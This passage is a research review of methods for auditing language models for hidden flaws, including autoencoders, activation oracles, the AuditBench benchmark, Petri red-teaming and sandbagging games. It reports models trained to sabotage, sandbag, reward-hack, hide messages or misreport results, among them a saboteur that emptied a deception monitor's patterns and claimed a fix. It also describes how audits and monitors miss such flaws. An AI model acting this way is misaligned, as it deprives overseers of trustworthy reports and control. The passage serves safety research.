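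However, they knew about the behaviour before they used the tool. They chose the five conversations because the model had visibly answered in the wrong language. A dictionary might also have been enough to suggest the cause, because a latent for Russia began firing on the word "next", well before "vodka". A general dictionary probably has such a latent, since Russia is a common subject.

### Invented details

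NLA explanations also contain false statements, which the researchers call confabulation. For a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

To find out which claims deserve more trust, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against that text. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a relevant source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

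The reconstructor provides another check. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. If $z_{-c}$ is the description without claim $c$, the change in error is

$$\Delta_c = \|x - R(z_{-c})\|^2 - \|x - R(z)\|^2$$

On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

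All these checks concern statements about the text, which the auditor can read. The auditor can't check a statement about a hidden motive this way. An auditor of the Haiku organism who followed the researchers' advice would have trusted repeated references to reward-model bias more than a single mention of an Oxford study. The study was a real part of the organism's training, but it could easily have been another invented detail.

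Other methods can test what an explanation implies about the model's computation. In one conversation, researchers rigged Opus 4.6's tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. NLA explanations at that point mentioned deception. The researchers then traced which latents had contributed to the answer. They found that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool's output. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy when it gave the answer but had not planned to deceive.

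The researchers checked whether the explanations track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests. In all 11 tests they tried, this lowered the share of conversations with signs of awareness or left it unchanged. The result supports using the measurement to compare conditions, but it doesn't show whether any single explanation is correct.

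### Which inputs and which tokens

With an NLA, an auditor of the Haiku organism no longer has to guess that reward models are the dangerous subject before training the tool, but they still have to choose inputs to run the organism on. Almost any conversation would work for this organism. A flaw like the medical chatbot's, however, may not appear in the activations until a prompt names the clinic.

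Even the right input might not be enough to expose a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a backdoored model may be unable to put its trigger into words, although other methods can detect the trigger in its activations.

*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* shows how much the inputs can matter. It tested public NLAs on 84 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For the reward wireheading behaviour, the score rose from zero with single prompts to 0.34 with longer tests that supplied the context in which the behaviour appears. The tester scored the explanations against a known list of behaviours and made only five runs per model, so the test gives little idea of how well an auditor would do without the list.

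The auditor also has to choose which tokens to explain, because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider anything longer impractical. A dictionary takes much less compute to run because its encoder is a simple calculation.

In their study of evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation. If the relevant computation occupies 1% of a reply, a sample of that size has about a 60% chance of missing it. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly voiced suspicion of the test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, apparently because the sample usually missed the short passage where the model voiced it. The suspicion was also absent from explanations for tokens right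 next to that passage, so the auditor may have to pick almost exactly the right tokens.

An auditor can reduce the reading by averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training a dictionary. Anthropic reported an experiment with this method in June 2026, using Qwen 2.5 7B and LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9, the strongest latents in an ordinary dictionary were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the turn-averaged dictionary was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one turn from another.

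### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into words, but it answers a question instead of writing a free description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models as oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025), using several kinds of examples with known answers. In an example from one dataset, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

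Training the oracles on more kinds of examples consistently improved them, and they also worked on models and tasks unlike those in their training. One suspect model had learned to help users guess the word "tree" without saying it, as in the game Taboo. An oracle identified both the game and the word from the model's activations.

The need for examples with known answers limits an oracle's training data. Researchers can easily label the language of a passage or the instructions in a prompt, but they rarely have labelled examples of a motive that nobody has discovered. An NLA can train on any text because the activation itself is the answer. Part of an oracle's training, predicting the words before or after an activation, also needs no labels. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that the largest improvements will probably come from better tasks of this kind.

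The auditor also has to choose what to ask the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian. Such a specific question would also be leading, and an oracle could answer yes without using any information from the activation. A general question about the model's goal avoids this problem but may miss a flaw unrelated to goals.

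When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rephrasing a question also changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, so a correct answer may contain only what an auditor could have learned by reading the conversation.

### What developers inspect now

Anthropic's usual procedure, as its interpretability team described it in June 2026, is to find conversations with worrying behaviour and then look for the latents active in them. For Opus 4.6, its researchers also started from the latents. They chose latents for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness, and monitored them across a fraction of the conversations from the later stages of training. One group of latents for evaluation awareness fired for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement-learning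 transcripts, which led the researchers to several training environments that looked like tests. They didn't need to suspect those environments beforehand, but the method depended on including evaluation awareness in the list.

By September 2026, an agent was doing much of the reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a Claude-based investigator that used an NLA to look for places where the model's activations differed from its words or went beyond its visible behaviour. The investigator inspected transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

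In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won "decisively" in test runs, but it had no way to run code. The explanations at those words described the result as made up. In another transcript, the model handled a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, but the explanations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

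Anthropic has since applied this kind of review to its automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

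This limits what auditors can learn about ordinary use from the transcripts, however well an NLA describes them. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding test but in less than 1% of real conversations on its website.

The audit transcripts also depend on the prompts someone supplies. Anthropic started from about 2,100 instructions describing situations to investigate, and two investigator models each used every instruction to hold conversations with Mythos 5.1. This covers far more situations than a person could try by hand, but if none of the conversations triggers a hidden behaviour, the NLA may have no trace of it to describe.

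## Red-team prompts and activation prompts in blind audits

A red-teamer chooses prompts to try to make the model visibly misbehave. An auditor with a dictionary only needs the prompts to activate something relevant inside the model. *AuditBench*, a collection of test models from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, lets us compare the two approaches on the same flaws.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

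The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in ordinary replies. Others appear only in specific circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it appears to be generating synthetic training data.

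The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, two using 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and two using 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess. For one model in each pair, they used ordinary fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions edited out, and for the other they used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises confessions and proved more effective.

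An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigates each of the 56 models. It is told that the model has a planted behaviour, but not which one. It can always chat with the model, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour, which makes the test easier than a real audit. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

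| Tool added to ordinary chat | Source of the prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | 106 instructions written in advance | 30.9% |
| Batches of text completions | A second model | 58.0% |
| Batches of simulated user messages | A second model | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies with forced openings | A second model | 51.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 50 fixed questions | Little benefit on any type of model |

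### Seeds written in advance

Petri is an automated red-teaming tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing in ordinary language what to investigate. An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario and talks to the model under test, playing the user and any software tools. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

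The seeds determine which flaws Petri is likely to find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that when its developers write seeds, they spend most of their time listing possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They test drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. That release added 70 seeds on subjects such as collusion between AI agents, for a total of 181. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170.

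*AuditBench* used the first version of Petri, running each of 106 default seeds three times on every model. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 conversations that the judge had rated most concerning or bizarre, and open the full transcripts. Its overall success rate fell by nearly five percentage points, but the effect varied widely between behaviours:

| Hidden behaviour | Found with ordinary chat | Found with Petri summaries |
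|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information that might lead to harm to animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Petri's longer conversations gave the model more chances to give in to a mistaken user, a behavior that the agent's single questions brought out only inconsistently. But many of the default seeds concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with animal welfare. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents using ordinary chat almost never raised. Besides missing the flaw, seeds on the wrong subject therefore displaced a search that usually worked. Text from an unrelated domain can harm a dictionary in a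 similar way.

A red-teamer who has guessed the right behaviour may still need to know how to bring it out. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor a description of the behaviour to look for and varied what else it could read. One behaviour was reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When the auditor could also read transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target. In one pairing, the average rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

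In a follow-up experiment, giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark produced most of the increase, so the transcripts were not the main cause. The abstract probably gave the auditor a better idea of the behaviour and the situations that lead to it. Giving the auditor a real codebase, which other researchers had used to make tests more realistic, lowered the scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Scores in the other two pairings were already near the bottom of the scale.

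Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, and the benefit of transcripts disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently. The effect sizes are uncertain because each condition had only about 20 conversations. But a low score from Petri may mean that the auditor built the wrong scenario, even when it was testing for the right behavior.

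### Prompts written by another model

The three most successful tools in *AuditBench* used a second model to write many varied prompts. For text completions, that model wrote 20 or 100 openings at a time, such as the start of an internal memo or a sentence that broke off before a confession. The audited model continued each one as plain text, without chat formatting. The investigator could suggest a direction but did not have to.

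When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did not try text completion at all in two-thirds of its runs, and the tool gave no improvement over ordinary chat. The large batches provided the exploration that the agent did not do on its own.

Much of the gain depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained with synthetic documents, text completions gave success rates of 86.6% with ordinary fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% with KTO. The average over all 56 models was 58.0%, so the rate on models trained with conversations must have been about 31%. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 can write similar documents when given a suitable opening, so the auditor doesn't have to name the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same kind of memorisation to recover triggers from text that backdoored models produced.

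The second model's instructions also included a small hint that the planted behaviour was related to general worries about AI safety and was not harmful or toxic. This excludes many possible behaviours, although it does not point to flattery or animal welfare.

Simulated user messages could even reveal which users trigger a behaviour. When the tool had the model that favours Anthropic researchers write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas agents using ordinary chat rarely found it. None of the tools that read or changed the model's activations helped find it.

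### Fifty questions for the dictionary

The sparse autoencoder tool gave the agent a fixed report and didn't let it inspect activations on its own prompts. To make the report, the researchers ran each model on 50 questions about hidden goals and limits, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" The questions didn't name a suspected behaviour, and they came from a set the researchers also used to test whether models would confess.

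At each token, the tool took the 50 strongest latents from Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary, which the Llama replication of the hidden-objective audit used. If each question and its formatting take up 40 tokens, the whole set produces 100,000 labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed latents for grammar and formatting, and discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme.

The filter's instructions were to reject latents about an assistant's communication style and favour those about concrete subjects. That suits a search for a bias against AI regulation, but it may remove stylistic latents, such as those for flattery or growing enthusiasm. The agent would then never see those latents, even if the questions had activated them.

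Some of the tool's poor results probably come from the questions. The model that plants flaws in reward functions does so only when it writes one, and a question about secret goals doesn't prompt it to write one. Natural language autoencoders did better on this behaviour with more suitable context, but nobody has repeated the *AuditBench* experiment with questions about suspected subjects, so we can't tell how much the dictionary's results would have improved.

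But the same 50 questions were enough for one of the less obvious behaviours, scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. On the version trained with documents and ordinary fine-tuning, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The questions had activated latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up with questions about policy until the model showed its bias. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may overstate how much the sparse autoencoder would help with a new flaw.

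Activation oracles, which give written answers to questions about activations, found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. They read an earlier layer but used the same 50 questions, so the questions can't be why agents with the dictionary still failed half the time.

In another case, agents received the right information but missed its importance. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The report on this model included latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but didn't check for this cheating. They made similar mistakes without a dictionary. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

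McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, say that the dictionary captures only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because its training data was limited. Before releasing it, they also removed about 3.5% of its latents. Some were dead, and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. Goodfire offers the removed latents to safety researchers on request. Their absence probably made little difference to flattery or AI regulation, but an auditor of violent content could not make up for it by choosing different inspection text.

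#### Reading the transcript itself

An August 2026 experiment largely removes the problem of choosing inspection text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

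The researchers then gave an agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder to read the model's activations on that transcript. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested. This held for agents from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool.

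The agents used what they read, which sometimes helped them but about as often misled them or left out what mattered. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This task differs from finding a hidden flaw because the transcript already shows the behaviour. A latent that points to something absent from the transcript might still help an auditor. But poor results in this experiment are hard to blame on inspection text alone, since the agents were reading activations from the conversation that showed the behaviour.

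#### Asking the model to describe itself

Generic questions can work better when the model has learned to answer them. For *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each version describe its own behaviour when asked, for example, whether it had any unusual characteristics. An auditor can attach the adapter to a newly fine-tuned version of the same model and ask the same questions.

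With the adapter, the *AuditBench* agent succeeded 59% of the time. The best alternative in that comparison reached 53%, and the best tool based on activations reached 44%. In *AuditBench*'s own results, text completions scored 58.0%, almost as high as the adapter.

The adapter can also report a behaviour without its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's training had included no examples of ciphers. For seven of the nine models, at least one of five attempts identified the willingness to comply with harmful requests, but the adapter never reported the cipher. The Llama replication of the hidden-objective model reported 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it did not report the objective that connected them, which was to please reward models.

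### Finding a saboteur with 700 seeds

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its red-teaming procedure on models trained to sabotage the company. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made three saboteurs and two harmless models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs learned from transcripts of real coding work and, in one case, real questions from staff. They sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mainly when the work concerned Anthropic.

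The audit used Petri with the settings Anthropic would use before a release, including about 700 seeds and 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, a researcher, then had two hours to read the results and classify the five models as saboteurs or harmless. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each harmless model a less than 50% chance.

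In one transcript, a user asked a saboteur model to repair an AI output monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the program used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated part of the audit identified only one saboteur on its own. For the other two, the sabotage usually appeared in the summaries of individual transcripts but not in the overall reports, and their average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. A rare behaviour has little effect on an average. Suppose that 300 of 2,100 transcripts involve relevant coding work, and the model sabotages the work in 1% of those 300. An auditor can expect three examples and has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. But on a ten-point scale, changing three scores from the lowest to the highest raises the average across all 2,100 by only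 about 0.01. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The seeds did not need to contain an exact trigger. Scenarios with an AI agent working on code were close enough to the triggers, and the sabotage had also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time on ordinary coding transcripts from Anthropic's customers, yet the audit found clear examples from both.

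That kind of scenario was essential because, on most tests outside Anthropic's work, the saboteurs behaved much like the harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that an auditor would struggle to tell them apart "without data from the relevant distributions". The team had trained the models on real internal use partly to find out whether Petri could imitate such data.

Bowman knew that he was looking for sabotage. Petri's judge already had a score for unprompted sabotage of Anthropic, because someone had thought of that danger before the game. He also found many of the incriminating transcripts through a more general score for bizarre behaviour, so he might have found some of them without suspecting anything specific. But the models did not try to hide from the audit. The researchers expect that sabotage that looked like plausible mistakes would be much harder to detect, because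 no single transcript would prove it.

### Reading sandbagging models after the game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied a flaw of this harder kind in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means underperforming on a test to hide an ability. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on several tests, often by imitating a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles.

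A blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying classifiers for deception to the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models, which the red team had given distracting habits. When the blue team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The blue team did not try sparse autoencoders because training one for every model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's sparse autoencoder to Cedar and Oak, two models derived from Llama 3.3 70B. They ran it on 100 samples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and on the test logs from the game. Neither set of text required the password.

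Both models looked unusual even on the ordinary instructions. In Cedar, a latent labelled as explaining a programming error was among the ten strongest in all 100 samples. In Oak, a latent for careful, hedged language was in the top ten in 99 samples, and one for rejecting the user's request in 60. In the original Llama, the most frequent latent concerned step-by-step reasoning and was in the top ten in only 20 samples.

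A blue team might have taken these latents as weak evidence that the models were knowingly making errors or holding something back. But Cedar's second most frequent latent, which appeared in 81 samples, was labeled as grammatical particles in Indonesian and Malay. This could be a trace of a distracting habit, or fine-tuning may have changed what activates the latents. If fine-tuning did change this, the label about programming errors may be just as misleading.

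The test logs contained the sandbagging itself, but the results were no clearer. In Cedar, a latent for acknowledging possible mistakes fired more on the tests than on Alpaca, after the researchers adjusted for its lower level on Alpaca. However, the latent was not among Cedar's strongest and corresponded only weakly to how much the model underperformed. In Oak, supplying the password did not significantly change the latent's activation.

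The original Llama might also have looked like a sandbagger if the blue team had audited it. Its strongest latent on the tests was labelled as explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. The researchers had no suitable dictionary for the game's three harmless models, so they could not check how often such mistakes would occur.

They remained "largely divided" on whether the dictionary would have helped the blue team. Some latents were suspicious enough to justify a closer look, but a team with 160 person-hours and several false leads might have found them as confusing as the rest of the evidence. The team also had no access to the original Llama, so it could not have seen which latents were unusual for Cedar and Oak. Better inspection text would not have solved either problem.

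The introspection adapter gave a somewhat clearer signal on the same two models. Shenoy and colleagues found that 33.0% of its answers included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models without that flaw. The adapter's answers did not describe what Cedar or Oak did, and an auditor could not have relied on a single answer.

### How much each prompt has to achieve

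A red-team prompt has to put the model in circumstances that trigger the flaw, and the model has to misbehave visibly. Let $c$ be the share of prompts that create such circumstances, $r$ the chance that the model then misbehaves, and $j$ the chance that a reader notices. If $n$ prompts are independent, the chance of finding the flaw is

$$P_{\text{red}} = 1 - (1 - c\,r\,j)^n$$

An activation prompt has to activate a feature related to the flaw, which happens for a share $a$ of prompts. The dictionary must also contain a latent for that feature, with probability $h$, and someone must recognise what it means, with probability $g$. For $m$ prompts,

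$$P_{\text{act}} = h\,g\,\big[1 - (1 - a)^m\big]$$

In this example with invented numbers, a red-teamer tries 2,100 prompts, one in 1,000 of which creates the right circumstances for misbehaviour. The model misbehaves in 10% of those cases, and a reader notices 90% of the time. An auditor with a dictionary runs 50 prompts, 5% of which activate a related feature. There is a 60% chance that the dictionary has a latent for that feature, and the auditor has a 20% chance of recognising it if so.

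| Change to the example | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming, as described | 17% |
| Red-team prompts ten times as likely to create the right circumstances | 85% |
| Dictionary, as described | 11% |
| Every activation prompt activates the feature | 12% |
| The auditor is twice as likely to recognise the latent | 22% |
| Only one activation prompt in 1,000 activates the feature | 0.6% |

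In this example, the dictionary needs far fewer prompts, and they are already about 92% likely to activate the feature. Better prompts would add little, but a better reader would double the chance of success. The agents that saw latents for programming problems and missed the cheating were in roughly this position. The red-teamer would gain most from a better guess about the circumstances.

Kissane and colleagues' experiments on refusal help explain why $a$ can be much larger than $c$. The chat text that gave them a better refusal latent did not have to make the model refuse anything. Likewise, almost any conversation activated the latent for reward-model biases in the Haiku organism. The last row of the table is closer to the case of the medical chatbot, where an auditor with a dictionary may need the trigger just as a red-teamer does.

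Neither method needs a good guess when a flaw is common and visible. While checking *AuditBench*, the researchers had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the investigator's conversations for unusual behaviour that nobody had planted. Nobody had written a prompt to look for this particular flaw, but the scan found that some models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This occurred in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO. The researchers traced it to mistakes in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, corrected the data and repeated their experiments.

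For a less obvious flaw, an auditor can use activations to decide what to ask. In the AI-regulation case, latents about governance led the agent to the subject, but the model's answers about legislation revealed the bias. A sandbagging model, which imitates a weaker one, may never give such a revealing answer. For this case, Taylor and colleagues suggest suppressing or strengthening the suspicious latents and checking whether the model's test scores change.
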